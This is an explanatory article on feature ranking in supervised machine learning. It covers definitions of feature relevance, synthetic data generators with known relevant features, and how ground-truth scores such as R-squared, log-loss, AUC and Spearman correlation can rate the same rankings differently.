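# Testing feature rankers on synthetic data with known relevant features, and whether the scores predict model performance

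## What does a feature ranker produce, and when is a feature relevant?

Supervised machine learning starts from a table of examples. In a medical table, each row might be a patient. One column, the target, holds what a model should predict, such as whether the patient is ill. The other columns, the features, hold what the model may use to predict it. A feature ranker takes such a table and scores or ranks every feature by how much it matters to the target. Feature selection means keeping some features and dropping the rest, often by ranking them and keeping those above a cutoff.

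In 1997, few fields used datasets with more than 40 features, according to *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003). By 2003, gene-expression datasets, which record how active each gene is in a tissue sample, had between 6,000 and 60,000 features, usually for fewer than 100 patients. A model trained on so many features and so few patients easily fits noise. Removing features saves time and storage, and sometimes makes the model more accurate.

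People also rank features to explain a model they have already trained. *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) gives the example of a model that puts great weight on a feature an expert knows is useless for the task. With the ranking, people can find this fault before they rely on the model. *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* points out that in biology and medicine the ranking may itself be the main result. A researcher with gene activity data from healthy and diseased patients wants a list of candidate genes to study in the laboratory, and the order matters even if nobody builds a predictor from the list.

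### Three forms of output

Rankers differ in how much detail they return. The most detailed output is an importance vector, with one number per feature. Suppose a ranker gives three features the raw scores 1, 4 and 0. Dividing each by their sum turns them into the vector that Overschie uses as an example:

w = (0.2, 0.8, 0.0)

The entries now add up to one, so vectors from different rankers share a scale. (The division presupposes scores of zero or more; a method that can return negative scores needs some adjustment first.)

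A selected subset records only whether each feature is kept (1) or dropped (0). Keeping every feature that scores above zero turns the example into (1, 1, 0), while keeping only those above the mean score of one third turns it into (0, 1, 0). The same importance vector therefore yields different subsets depending on the threshold, which the analyst has to choose because the scores don't determine it.

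The third form, a rank order, gives the order of the features but not the distances between their scores. Overschie writes the example as (2, 3, 1), where the highest number marks the most important feature. Many other authors give the most important feature rank 1, which turns the same order into (2, 1, 3), so anyone comparing published rankings has to check which convention each one uses. The vector (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) has the same rank order as the example even though its first two features are nearly tied, so the ranks are not enough to recover the importance vector. Some methods produce only ranks. Recursive feature elimination, for example, repeatedly fits a model and drops the lowest-scoring feature, then reports the order in which it dropped them.

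### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

The usual taxonomy sorts methods by their relation to the predictive model. A filter scores features from the data alone, before anyone trains a model. The simplest one ranks each feature Xᵢ by the square of its Pearson correlation with the target Y,

R(i) = cov(Xᵢ, Y) / √(var(Xᵢ) · var(Y)),

which measures how well a straight line through that single feature fits the target.

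A wrapper trains a chosen model on many different subsets of features and judges each subset by the model's accuracy on held-out data. For example, backward elimination with a decision tree starts from all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose absence lowers accuracy the least. Listing the features from last removed to first removed gives a ranking.

An embedded method gets its feature scores from training a model. For example, the lasso fits a linear regression with a penalty, λ Σ|βⱼ|, on the size of the coefficients βⱼ. The penalty drives many coefficients to zero, and the absolute values of the others can serve as importance scores if the features are on a common scale.

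Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, cite a count of 129 new feature selection methods between 1990 and 2020, of which 55 were filters, 49 wrappers and 25 embedded methods. Researchers generally expect wrappers to beat embedded methods and embedded methods to beat filters on predictive performance, but filters sometimes beat both. Ebiele and colleagues consider it very difficult to predict which method will perform best on a given problem.

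### What makes a feature relevant

Marking a ranking as right or wrong requires a definition of relevance that does not depend on any ranker. An obvious candidate is that a feature is relevant if knowing its value changes the odds of the target. The exclusive-or function, XOR, shows why this will not do. It returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y = XOR(X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
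| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally likely, Y is 1 half the time, whether X₁ is 0 or 1. The same is true of X₂. Each feature therefore has zero correlation with Y, and zero mutual information, a measure that also detects non-linear dependence. Yet the two features together determine Y completely. A ranker that scores features one at a time cannot distinguish X₁ and X₂ from random noise, however much data it gets.

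Some filters avoid this problem. Relief, a ranker from 1992, picks an example at random, finds its nearest neighbour in the same class and the nearest one in the other class, and raises the score of features whose values differ more across classes than within them. Relief uses all the features to find neighbours, so X₂ affects the score it gives X₁.

A workable definition has to take the other features into account in the same way. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, proposed two degrees of relevance, and Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, restated them in the form that later work cites. Write Sᵢ for the set of all features except Xᵢ. The feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if there are values xᵢ, sᵢ and y, with p(Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) > 0, such that

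p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

Someone who already knows every other feature can still learn something about the target from Xᵢ. The feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds for some smaller set S′ᵢ drawn from Sᵢ:

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ).

A weakly relevant feature carries information that the other features together also carry. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant.

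Both features in the XOR table are strongly relevant. John and colleagues added three more features to show strong relevance, weak relevance and irrelevance in one example. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the target is still XOR(X₁, X₂). X₁ is strongly relevant, since nothing can replace it. X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, since each can replace the other. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. John and colleagues also tested four single-grade definitions of relevance on this example. One made all five features relevant, one made none relevant, and two made only X₁ relevant. Selecting only X₁ would be a poor choice for a model, because X₁ predicts nothing without either X₂ or X₄.

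Two features can be strongly correlated without either being redundant. Two instruments that measure the same quantity with independent errors give strongly correlated readings, but averaging the readings reduces the error by a factor of √2, as Guyon and Elisseeff show with two simulated classes. Each reading adds information about the target that the other lacks, so both are strongly relevant. A feature is redundant in the strict sense only if the other features already contain all its information about the target, as with an exact copy.

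A feature can get a positive importance score even if it is redundant. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give the example of a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and Y is X₃ plus noise. Once X₃ is known, the other two features add nothing. They score the features with Shapley values, a popular method that averages how much each feature adds over every order in which the features could enter the model. The three features get 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, or about 0.11, 0.28 and 0.61 when scaled to sum to 1. X₁ and X₂ together get nearly two fifths of the total importance, although both are redundant given X₃.

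Zheng and Raskutti don't consider those values mistaken, because they see attribution and selection as different questions. Attribution is about how much a feature contributes, and selection is about whether the other features make it redundant. For selection, they replace the average with the minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one order. This relies on an assumption they call null monotonicity, that a feature which adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. XOR violates this assumption. X₁ adds nothing on its own but everything once X₂ is present, so the minimum would wrongly give it a score of zero.

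### Every relevant feature, or the smallest set that predicts best

Even when we know which features are strongly and weakly relevant, the list we want depends on the goal. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two problems. The all-relevant problem is to find every feature that is strongly or weakly relevant. The minimal-optimal problem is to find the smallest set that allows the best possible classification. A feature belongs to this smallest set if changing its value can change the prediction of the Bayes classifier, the ideal rule that always predicts the more likely class based on the true probabilities.

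Their argument for the longer list comes from biology. Transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, are often present in tiny amounts, so the microarrays of the time measured the genes for them poorly. A subset chosen for accuracy will tend to leave out these genes in favour of ones with a cleaner signal, even though transcription factors are often implicated in cancer. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a cheap diagnostic test, but a biologist who wants to know how the disease works may miss the most interesting gene.

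Kohavi and John claimed that the Bayes classifier needs all the strongly relevant features and possibly some of the weakly relevant ones. Nilsson and colleagues corrected both parts of this claim. Their counterexample to the first part has a single feature X between 0 and 1, and the probability of the positive class is X/2. X is strongly relevant because this probability depends on it. But the probability never exceeds a half, so the Bayes classifier always predicts the negative class, whatever the value of X. The feature is therefore needed for calibrated probabilities but not for class labels.

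The second half of the correction is a theorem that the minimal-optimal set contains only strongly relevant features if noise makes every combination of feature values possible and exact ties between the classes have probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover the five-feature XOR example, because X₄ is the exact opposite of X₂ and so some combinations never occur. Most measured data contain noise, so Nilsson and colleagues think weakly relevant features are rarely needed in practice. They illustrate this with ten features in five pairs, where the first feature in each pair is the class label plus noise and the second is the first plus more noise. The ideal classifier adds up the first feature in each pair and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, made fewer errors on average when they trained it on those five features than on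 all ten, at sample sizes from 10 to 100.

The two problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Under the theorem's conditions, and with enough data, you can find the minimal-optimal set by removing each feature in turn and checking whether the error rises. For *n* features, that takes *n* checks in addition to the full model. Finding all the relevant features can require a search through every subset, because a weakly relevant feature may be detectable only in combination with one particular set of other features. The proof builds such cases from a many-variable version of XOR. With 30 features, each one can be combined with 2²⁹ possible sets of the others, or about 537 million. Nilsson and colleagues obtain manageable algorithms only by making further assumptions about the data, which rule out pure XOR.

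Later work has adapted the idea of a smallest sufficient set to other targets. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) defines it for regression as the smallest set S for which E[Y | X] = E[Y | X_S], which means that the features in S predict the average of Y as well as all the features do. The paper adds that such a set may not always exist. Exact copies of features can cause this, as in the five-feature XOR example, where {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} are equally small and equally good, so there is no single smallest set.

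### Two ways of judging a ranking

These definitions sort features into groups but don't rank them. Whether one strongly relevant feature matters more than another depends on how importance is defined. Every ranker implicitly chooses a definition, and *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* notes that there is no unified one. Researchers have nonetheless found two ways to evaluate a ranking.

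One way to judge a feature ranking is to compare it with a known answer. This requires data whose relevant features someone fixed in advance, usually by writing the program that generated the target. The ground-truth score measures how closely the ranking matches the features or weights in that program. The other way is to train a downstream model on the top-ranked features and measure how well it predicts held-out data. This works on any dataset, real or synthetic, but the result depends on the model and on how many features it receives.

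The second way has been much more common. Overschie tabulated ten papers, published between 1991 and 2018, that introduced ranking or selection methods. Eight reported the accuracy of a downstream model, and three used advance knowledge of which features were relevant.

Ground-truth scores need no further model, so two studies that use the same generator and score can compare their results directly. But most people apply rankers to real data, where the relevant features are unknown and the goal is often a working model. Finding the relevant features does not guarantee the best model. Kohavi and John constructed small cases in which the best subset for a particular model leaves out a relevant feature. If a ranker recovers the known features of synthetic data better than its rivals, will models trained on its top-ranked features also predict better?

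## How is data made so that the relevant features are known?

The relevant features in a synthetic dataset are known because the program that generates the data sets which features are related to the target. Depending on the program, the ground truth may only label each feature as relevant or irrelevant, or it may rank the features by relevance or include their exact weights. Generators also differ in which difficulties of real data they reproduce.

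### Clusters on a hypercube

For classification, Overschie's benchmark uses scikit-learn's *make_classification*, a function in a popular Python library for machine learning. The function builds a table in four steps:

1. It takes a hypercube with one dimension for each informative feature. With two informative features this is a square with four corners, and with four it has 16 corners. Each side is twice as long as a setting called the class separation.
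2. It places clusters of normally distributed points around some of the corners, with the same number of clusters for each class. Within each cluster it mixes the informative features by a random linear combination, which makes them correlated.
3. It adds redundant columns, which are random linear combinations of the informative ones, and repeated columns, which are exact copies of informative or redundant ones. It fills the remaining columns with random noise.
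4. It assigns a random class to a small share of the samples, 1% by default.

The function normally shuffles the columns. With shuffling turned off, the informative columns come first, so their positions identify the relevant features.

Overschie generated four datasets this way, called Synclf easy, medium, hard and very hard. Each has 10,000 samples, and they have 20, 30, 50 and 50 features, respectively. In Synclf hard, four features are informative and the other 46 are noise. The report's text once mentions five relevant features, but the configuration marks four. The three classes have three clusters each, so nine of the 16 corners hold a cluster. The class separation is 0.8, which makes the sides 1.6 long. The points in a cluster start with a standard deviation of 1, so neighbouring clusters overlap considerably. About 100 samples get a random class.

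The generator itself only tells us whether each column is informative. To get an importance vector, Overschie gives each of the four informative features a weight of 1 and divides by the sum:

w = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0, …, 0)

Overschie acknowledges that the equal weights are an assumption, and the generator does not guarantee that they are correct. The code in scikit-learn's *samples generator* file picks the corners at random without repeats. Suppose all three clusters of class A lie on the high side of X₁ and all three clusters of class B on the low side. X₁ alone then separates A from B fairly well. Suppose also that each of the three classes has two clusters on the high side of X₂ and one on the low side. A point's position along X₂ then gives almost no information about its class, and X₂ helps only in combination with other features. The ground truth still gives both features a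 weight of 0.25, so a ranker that correctly scored X₁ above X₂ would match it less closely than one that scored them the same.

Redundant columns would cause another problem, but Synclf hard has none. Suppose the program added a fifth column, X₅ = X₁ + 2X₂ − X₃ + X₄. Any one of the five columns could then be calculated from the other four, so none of them could be strongly relevant by Kohavi and John's definitions. The labels "informative" and "redundant" would only show which columns the program made first. A ranker that picked X₅ instead of X₁ would lose no information, but its choice would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the informative columns.

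### Regression with known coefficients

For a numerical target, scikit-learn's *make_regression* generates the features first and then computes the target from a random linear formula,

Y = b + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + ε,

where b is a constant, ε is Gaussian noise and only the informative features have non-zero coefficients. On request, scikit-learn also returns the coefficients, so here the ground truth includes a weight for every feature. Overschie used this function for four datasets called Synreg, with 10,000 samples and 10 or 20 features each. Overschie considers them more trustworthy than the Synclf datasets because they do not need the assumption of equal importance.

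Coefficients work as weights only if the features share a scale. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres, for example, divides its coefficient by 1,000. By default, scikit-learn draws features with a variance of one, which solves this problem.

Even when the coefficients are known exactly, "importance" can be defined in more than one way. If two independent features have equal variance and coefficients of 1 and 2, dividing each coefficient by their sum, as Overschie does, gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3. But each feature contributes to the target's variance in proportion to its squared coefficient, which gives weights of 1/5 and 4/5. A ranker that measures explained variance perfectly would therefore match the second set of weights but not the first.

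An optional setting makes the features correlated, as they often are in practice. A feature with a coefficient of zero may then predict the target quite well because it is correlated with a feature that has a large coefficient. Such a feature is weakly relevant, but its weight in the ground truth is zero. The function has no setting for curves, thresholds or interactions between features, which favors rankers that assume a linear formula, such as the lasso.

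### Mutual information shared within a group

*Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* describes three datasets, two of which deliberately include XOR, a relationship that a linear formula cannot produce. Each dataset has 1,000 examples and 100 features, and all values are 0 or 1. For each example, the program first draws the target at random and then generates feature values to fit it. A feature that is relevant on its own equals the target with probability p, as does the XOR of a relevant pair. The program uses values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for p. For the remaining features p is 0.5, which makes them irrelevant.

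Every relevant feature or pair also gets two redundant copies. The dataset *single* has single features of three strengths, which makes 9 relevant features including the copies. The dataset *pair* has XOR pairs of three strengths, which makes 18, and *combined* contains both kinds, which makes 27.

The ground truth is the mutual information between a group and the target, divided by the number of features in the group. For both kinds of group, the mutual information in bits works out as

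I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which gives these relevances:

| p | Single feature | Each member of an XOR pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.139 |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

This gives both weights and an order. In *combined*, a member of the strongest pair predicts nothing without its partner, but it still ranks above a single feature with p = 0.7.

Dividing the relevance within a pair makes sense because the two members play identical roles. Giving each copy the full relevance of the original is harder to justify. In *single*, the nine relevances add up to 1.28 bits, although the target contains only one bit. This ground truth therefore suits a researcher who wants to find every relevant feature, but not one who wants the smallest set that predicts best.

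If the copies are exact, the best classifier for *single* needs only one of the nine relevant features, one with p = 0.8. That feature gives odds of 4 to 1 for the value it indicates. If the features with p = 0.7 and p = 0.6 both indicate the other value, their combined odds are 7/3 × 3/2, or 3.5 to 1, which isn't enough to change the prediction. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 80%. According to *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings*, the ground-truth order should give the best possible model performance on these three datasets as features are added, but this need not hold in general.

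### Madelon and its probes

Scikit-learn's classification generator is adapted from the one Isabelle Guyon designed for Madelon, a dataset in the feature selection challenge of the 2003 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MADELON* (2008) describes the construction. Five informative features define a hypercube with a cluster at each of its 32 corners, and each cluster gets one of two class labels at random. Another 15 features are linear combinations of the first five. The remaining 480 of the 500 features (96%) are probes with no predictive power. The challenge had 2,000 training examples, 600 validation examples and 1,800 test examples, and the organisers shuffled the features so that their positions did not reveal which were probes.

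The random labels make it very hard to find the informative features one at a time. Any one of the five divides the corners into 16 with a high value and 16 with a low value. Each half contains about as many positive clusters as negative ones, so the feature alone is almost useless for predicting the class. With 16 clusters in each class, the most common split is nine to seven, which gives a weak signal to a ranker that scores features one at a time.

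The linear combinations make it unclear which features should count as relevant. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes all 20 non-probe features as informative, though redundant, but *Do we need hundreds of classifiers or a good feature selection?* (Morán-Fernández, Bolón-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos, 2020) lists only the original five as relevant. If a ranker's top five are all linear combinations, they are all correct under the first definition and all wrong under the second, even though they may contain exactly the same information as the original five.

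Madelon is one of ten synthetic datasets in their study, and three of the others handle redundancy better. SD1, SD2 and SD3 have 75 samples and just over 4,000 features, proportions similar to those of gene-expression data. Their relevant features form two, four and six groups of substitutes respectively, and a method has to select one feature from each group. Any member of a group counts as correct, but the answer key doesn't include weights or an order.

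Probes can also be made from real data instead of being drawn from a textbook distribution. In Gisette, another dataset in the 2003 challenge, the task is to tell handwritten fours from nines. According to the slides *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, it has 2,500 real features, which are pixels and products of pairs of pixels, and 2,500 probes made from permuted pairs. Permuting a column's values across the examples breaks its link with the target but keeps its distribution, so a ranker cannot identify the probe by its distribution alone.

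Guyon and Elisseeff also describe using probes outside benchmarks. An analyst can add random features to a real dataset, rank all the features, and discard any real feature that scores below a probe. This provides a cutoff even when the relevant features are unknown.

### Real data with added features

Gisette's probes are irrelevant by construction, but nobody knows which of its 2,500 real features are relevant. The same is true whenever someone adds artificial features to real data. Labeling every feature in such a dataset as relevant or irrelevant requires assuming that all the original features are relevant, and Overschie notes that this approach also treats them as equally relevant.

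The assumption is more plausible for some datasets than for others. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) point out that academic benchmarks often contain small sets of already selected features. They added three kinds of features to 12 real datasets, eight for classification and four for regression.

Random features are Gaussian noise, as in many earlier benchmarks. They make up half of all the features in one setting and three quarters in another.

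Corrupted features are copies of original features with noise added. They still predict the target if the original does, but they add nothing once the original is known, unlike the second reading in Guyon and Elisseeff's example of two instruments. A ranker that prefers the corrupted copy to the original is clearly wrong. But if it rejects both, we can't tell from the ground truth whether it was right, because the original may have been useless.

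Second-order features are products of randomly chosen original features. Data scientists often create such products deliberately. A product contains no information beyond that in its two factors, so it is strictly redundant. But a linear model cannot multiply features, so it may predict much better when given the product. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore don't treat choosing a second-order feature as an error, and say the choice has to be judged by the performance of a downstream model. For these features, the yes-or-no label still records who made the feature, but no longer shows whether a ranker should choose it.

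### Recording where each feature came from

A more recent generator addresses some of these problems by keeping a more detailed record. Cherpitel, Bäck and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Induced Bias and Search Dynamics in Multiobjective Unsupervised Feature Selection*, start with informative features for three classes from make_classification and add five other types:

- linear combinations of informative features
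- non-linear transformations of informative features
- independent Gaussian noise
- structured noise, which forms clusters that have nothing to do with the classes
- "sweep" features, which are copies of an informative feature with more and more noise added.

Structured noise is a harder test than Gaussian noise because it looks meaningful. This matters especially for the methods in the study, which select features without seeing the target. The sweep features in each series have an expected order, since a ranker should rank a cleaner copy above a noisier one.

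The generator also records each derived feature's lineage, meaning the informative features used to make it. Linear feature 10, for example, might come from informative features 1, 3 and 5. In one experiment, the search left out informative feature 1 but kept feature 80, which was derived from it. A yes-or-no key would count this as one relevant feature missed and one redundant feature wrongly selected. From the lineage, Cherpitel and colleagues could see that the selected features still carried the information from feature 1.

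They call the set of informative features the "naive ground truth". They do not claim it is the best possible subset, because a derived feature may be more compact or more predictive than the features it came from. At minimum, they require that a good subset contain no pure noise. Lineage makes it possible to recognise an acceptable substitute, but not to determine how useful each feature is.

### Do results on such data carry over to real data?

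The main argument for simulation is that it gives researchers control. Overschie quotes Urbanowicz and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that a researcher can systematically vary the important conditions while knowing which features are relevant, how they relate to the target and how much signal there is. This is rarely possible with real data. If a ranker performs badly on patient data, the cause might be a weak signal, an interaction between genes or too few patients. With a generator, the researcher can change the number of patients and keep everything else the same.

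Bolón-Canedo, Sánchez-Maroño and Alonso-Betanzos had made a related argument in an early review of feature selection on synthetic data, published in 2013. According to Overschie's summary, synthetic data can give statistically sound results because no inherent noise or redundancy interferes.

Cherepanova and colleagues see this cleanness as a weakness because real datasets rarely contain completely random features, whereas engineered features are often noisy or redundant to some degree. They also consider random features too easy to reject. In their tests, every ranker placed fewer random features than corrupted or second-order ones among its top k, where k was the number of original features. The rankers also agreed with each other most when the added features were random and least when they were second-order. A benchmark that uses only random noise may therefore show little difference between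 a good ranker and a mediocre one.

A simple calculation for the *single* dataset supports the same conclusion. The dataset's weakest relevant features equal the target 60% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. In a sample of 1,000, an irrelevant feature typically has a chance correlation of about 0.03 in either direction, and the largest among the 91 irrelevant features is usually below 0.1. Ranking features by their correlation with the target is therefore enough to put all nine relevant ones on top.

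But synthetic data can be made difficult. With 75 samples instead of 1,000, the typical chance correlation rises to about 0.12, and the largest among 4,000 irrelevant features would be around 0.4. A relevant feature with a true correlation of 0.2 could easily rank below many of them. XOR pairs, Madelon's random labels and structured noise make the task harder in other ways. Cherepanova and colleagues' corrupted and second-order features are also artificial, although they start from real columns. Their objection is a good reason to stop testing rankers on Gaussian noise alone, but not a reason to reject simulation.

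A harder objection to answer is that real data may have a different structure from anything the generators produce. Patients, for example, are unlikely to form neat clusters at the corners of a hypercube. Each generator also favours the rankers that share its assumptions. The lasso should do well on make_regression, but we can't infer much from that about how it will do on data with many interactions.

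Failures on synthetic data are probably more informative than successes. If a ranker can't find an XOR pair with a strong signal and thousands of examples, there is little reason to expect it to find one in a small, noisy medical dataset. Finding the pair shows that the ranker can detect this kind of interaction, but not whether the medical dataset contains any. Cherpitel and colleagues call tests on real data an essential next step for their work, and Overschie concludes that ground-truth scores should probably always come with an analysis of real data using downstream models.

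## How is a ranking scored against the known answer?

Some ground-truth scores use the importance values themselves, some use only their order, and some use only which features are selected. Which of two rankers is rated better can depend on the kind of score used.

A single example illustrates all of them, using the ground truth of Overschie's Synclf hard dataset, which has four relevant features weighted 0.25 each and 46 irrelevant ones. Ranker A gives 0.05 to each relevant feature and splits the remaining 0.8 evenly among the irrelevant ones, about 0.017 each. It ranks every relevant feature above every irrelevant one, but gives most of the total score to irrelevant features. Ranker B gives one third to each of three relevant features and zero to everything else, including the fourth relevant feature.

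### R-squared between importance vectors

Overschie's report came with benchmarking software, which Overschie, Alsahaf and Azzopardi (2022) published as *fseval*. For rankers that return importance vectors, the report proposes two scores. The first is R-squared, a standard measure of fit in regression. It treats every feature as a data point whose true weight wᵢ the ranker tries to predict with its own weight ŵᵢ:

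R² = 1 − Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² / Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²

Here w̄ is the mean of the true weights, 1/50 in the example, so the denominator is the squared error of a ranker that gives every feature the same score. That ranker gets an R² of 0, and one that reproduces the true weights gets 1. A ranker that puts all its weight on one irrelevant feature gets −4.4.

In the example, the denominator is 4 × 0.23² + 46 × 0.02² = 0.23. Ranker A's squared error is 4 × 0.2² + 46 × 0.0174², or about 0.174, so its R² is 0.24. Ranker B is off by one twelfth on three features and by a quarter on the one it missed. Its squared error is about 0.083, so its R² is 0.64, which is clearly better than A's.

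A scores low only because its vector mixes 13% true weights with 87% equal weights. For any such mixture with a share t of true weights, R² simplifies to 1 − (1 − t)². Any t above zero ranks the features in the correct order, so a perfectly ordered ranking can have any R² from just above 0 up to 1.

R² also falls when a ranker finds exactly the right features but weights them unequally. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the four relevant features give an R² of 0.78. It is hard to know whether unequal weights are a mistake on the Synclf datasets, because the equal true weights are an assumption.

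### Log-loss against relevance labels

Overschie's other score for importance vectors is log-loss, which is common in classification. It ignores the true weights and uses only a label sᵢ, which is 1 for a relevant feature and 0 for an irrelevant one. The ranker's weight ŵᵢ plays the role of a predicted probability that the feature is relevant:

L = −(1/p) Σ [ sᵢ ln ŵᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − ŵᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all p features, and lower is better. The formula printed in Overschie's report has ŵᵢ ln ŵᵢ where it should have sᵢ ln ŵᵢ. With the printed formula, a relevant feature with a score of zero would add nothing to the loss, and Ranker B would get 0.022, better than the 0.028 for the true weights. The published results evidently come from the correct formula. For example, ReliefF could get its log-loss of 0.17 on Synclf hard under the printed formula only if it gave nearly all the weight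 to a single irrelevant feature.

With the correct formula, Ranker A's log-loss is (4 × 3.00 + 46 × 0.0175)/50, or 0.26. Ranker B's is infinite, because B gave a relevant feature a score of exactly zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Software usually avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny constant, which is called clipping. If the constant is 10⁻¹⁵, the missed feature adds 34.5 to the sum and B's log-loss is 0.76. A therefore scores better than B on log-loss, although B scores better on R².

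A ranker that gives all 50 features the same score gets a log-loss of 0.33, which is better than B's, even though B found three of the four relevant features and no irrelevant ones. More than 90% of B's loss comes from the one feature it missed, and the size of that contribution depends on the clipping constant. B's log-loss would be 0.39 with a constant of 10⁻⁷, and 0.20 with a constant of 0.001, which would be better than A's. Overschie's report does not state the constant, so anyone comparing log-losses with the published ones should check the software.

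The minimum log-loss is normally zero, but a ranker cannot reach it if its weights have to add up to one. A loss of zero would require a weight of 1 on each of the four relevant features, a total of 4. The best a ranker can do is give each of these four, out of the 50 features, a weight of 0.25, for a log-loss of (4 ln 4)/50, or about 0.11. For r relevant features among p, the minimum is (r ln r)/p.

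This makes raw log-losses hard to interpret. In the example, a perfect vector has a loss of 0.11, which is the floor, and an uninformative, all-equal vector has a loss of 0.33. ReliefF's 0.17 is 29% of the way between them, a weaker result than its closeness to zero suggests. The floor also differs between datasets. With 10 relevant features among 20 it is 1.15, so a perfect ranker on that dataset would get a much higher loss than an uninformative ranker on the 50-feature one. Averaging log-losses over datasets only makes sense after adjusting for these differences.

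Log-loss can also score an accurate ranker worse than an inaccurate one when the relevant features differ in importance, as they do in the regression datasets. This is because log-loss is always lowest when the relevant features all get the same weight. Suppose the true weights of the four relevant features are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A ranker that reports them exactly gets a log-loss of 0.145, while one that reports four equal weights gets 0.111.

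### Scores that use only the order

R² and log-loss both depend on how a ranker spaces its scores. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten makes no difference, because dividing by the sum cancels it. But squaring Ranker A's scores before dividing by their sum would raise its R² from 0.24 to 0.60, and cubing them would raise it to 0.87, above Ranker B's, without changing the order of the features. Such differences can easily arise in practice, since some people use the absolute coefficients of a linear model as importance scores and others use the squares.

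Scores based on order avoid this, because they stay the same under any transformation that keeps the order and the ties. The most common one borrows the ROC curve from classification. Jong, Mary and colleagues (2004), in *Ensemble Feature Ranking*, go down the ranking one place at a time. At each place they record the share of relevant features found so far and the share of irrelevant features that came with them. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the ranking. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, where a tie counts as half:

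AUC = (number of correctly ordered pairs + ½ × number of tied pairs) / (r(p − r))

Ranker A has an area of 1. In B's ranking, three relevant features rank above all 46 irrelevant ones and the fourth ties with all of them, so the area is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Random order gives 0.5 on average. In Jong and colleagues' tests, a simple ranker that scored each feature separately by its cosine with the target got 0.49 on a non-linear target, no better than random order.

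The area counts every pair equally, which can be misleading when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose there are 4,000 of them, and the four relevant features rank 101st to 104th. The area is 0.975, but someone who takes the top hundred features gets none of the relevant ones. Jong and colleagues therefore also report how often the top-ranked feature is relevant, which matters to someone who builds up a set from the top. They also report the worst rank of any relevant feature, divided by p, which matters to someone who removes features from the bottom.

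Rego-Fernández, Bolón-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos, in *Scalability Analysis of mRMR for Microarray Data*, use close equivalents called one-error and coverage. One-error is 1 if the top feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and coverage is the worst rank of any relevant feature divided by p. They tested mRMR, a filter that looks for features related to the target but not to each other, on SD1, SD2 and SD3 with varying numbers of features and samples. On SD3, the hardest, mRMR looks poor by one-error, which never averaged below 0.8. It looks decent by coverage, which was 0.15 at best, meaning that all the relevant features were in the top 15% of the list.

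The ranking loss used by Rego-Fernández and colleagues needs more caution because it differs from the usual measure of that name. Ranking loss usually means the share of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant feature that are in the wrong order, which is 1 minus the AUC when there are no ties. They count only the irrelevant features ranked above the lowest relevant one, but still divide by the number of pairs, r(p − r), where r of the p features are relevant. In their example, four relevant and four irrelevant features are ranked in the order irrelevant, relevant, irrelevant, relevant, relevant, relevant, irrelevant, irrelevant. Seven of the 16 pairs are in the wrong order, a share of 0.44, but their formula gives 2/16, or 0.125. Their loss cannot exceed 1/r, so the worst possible ranking in this example would score only 0.25.

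Separability, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used in 2003, is the lowest score of any relevant feature minus the highest score of any irrelevant one. If it is positive, a threshold can separate the two groups perfectly. Ranker A gets 0.033 and B gets 0. The sign depends only on the order of the features, but the size again depends on the scale of the scores, so separability is safest read as a yes-or-no answer. It is also a strict test, since one irrelevant feature among thousands can make it negative by scoring high by chance.

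### Spearman correlation and the problem of ties

*Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* considers both AUC and separability too coarse for judging rankings, because they only distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. If one relevant feature matters ten times as much as another, neither measure registers which comes first. The paper suggests that Spearman's rank correlation might be more appropriate. Without ties it is

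ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (p(p² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between a feature's true rank and its estimated rank. When there are ties, each tied feature gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

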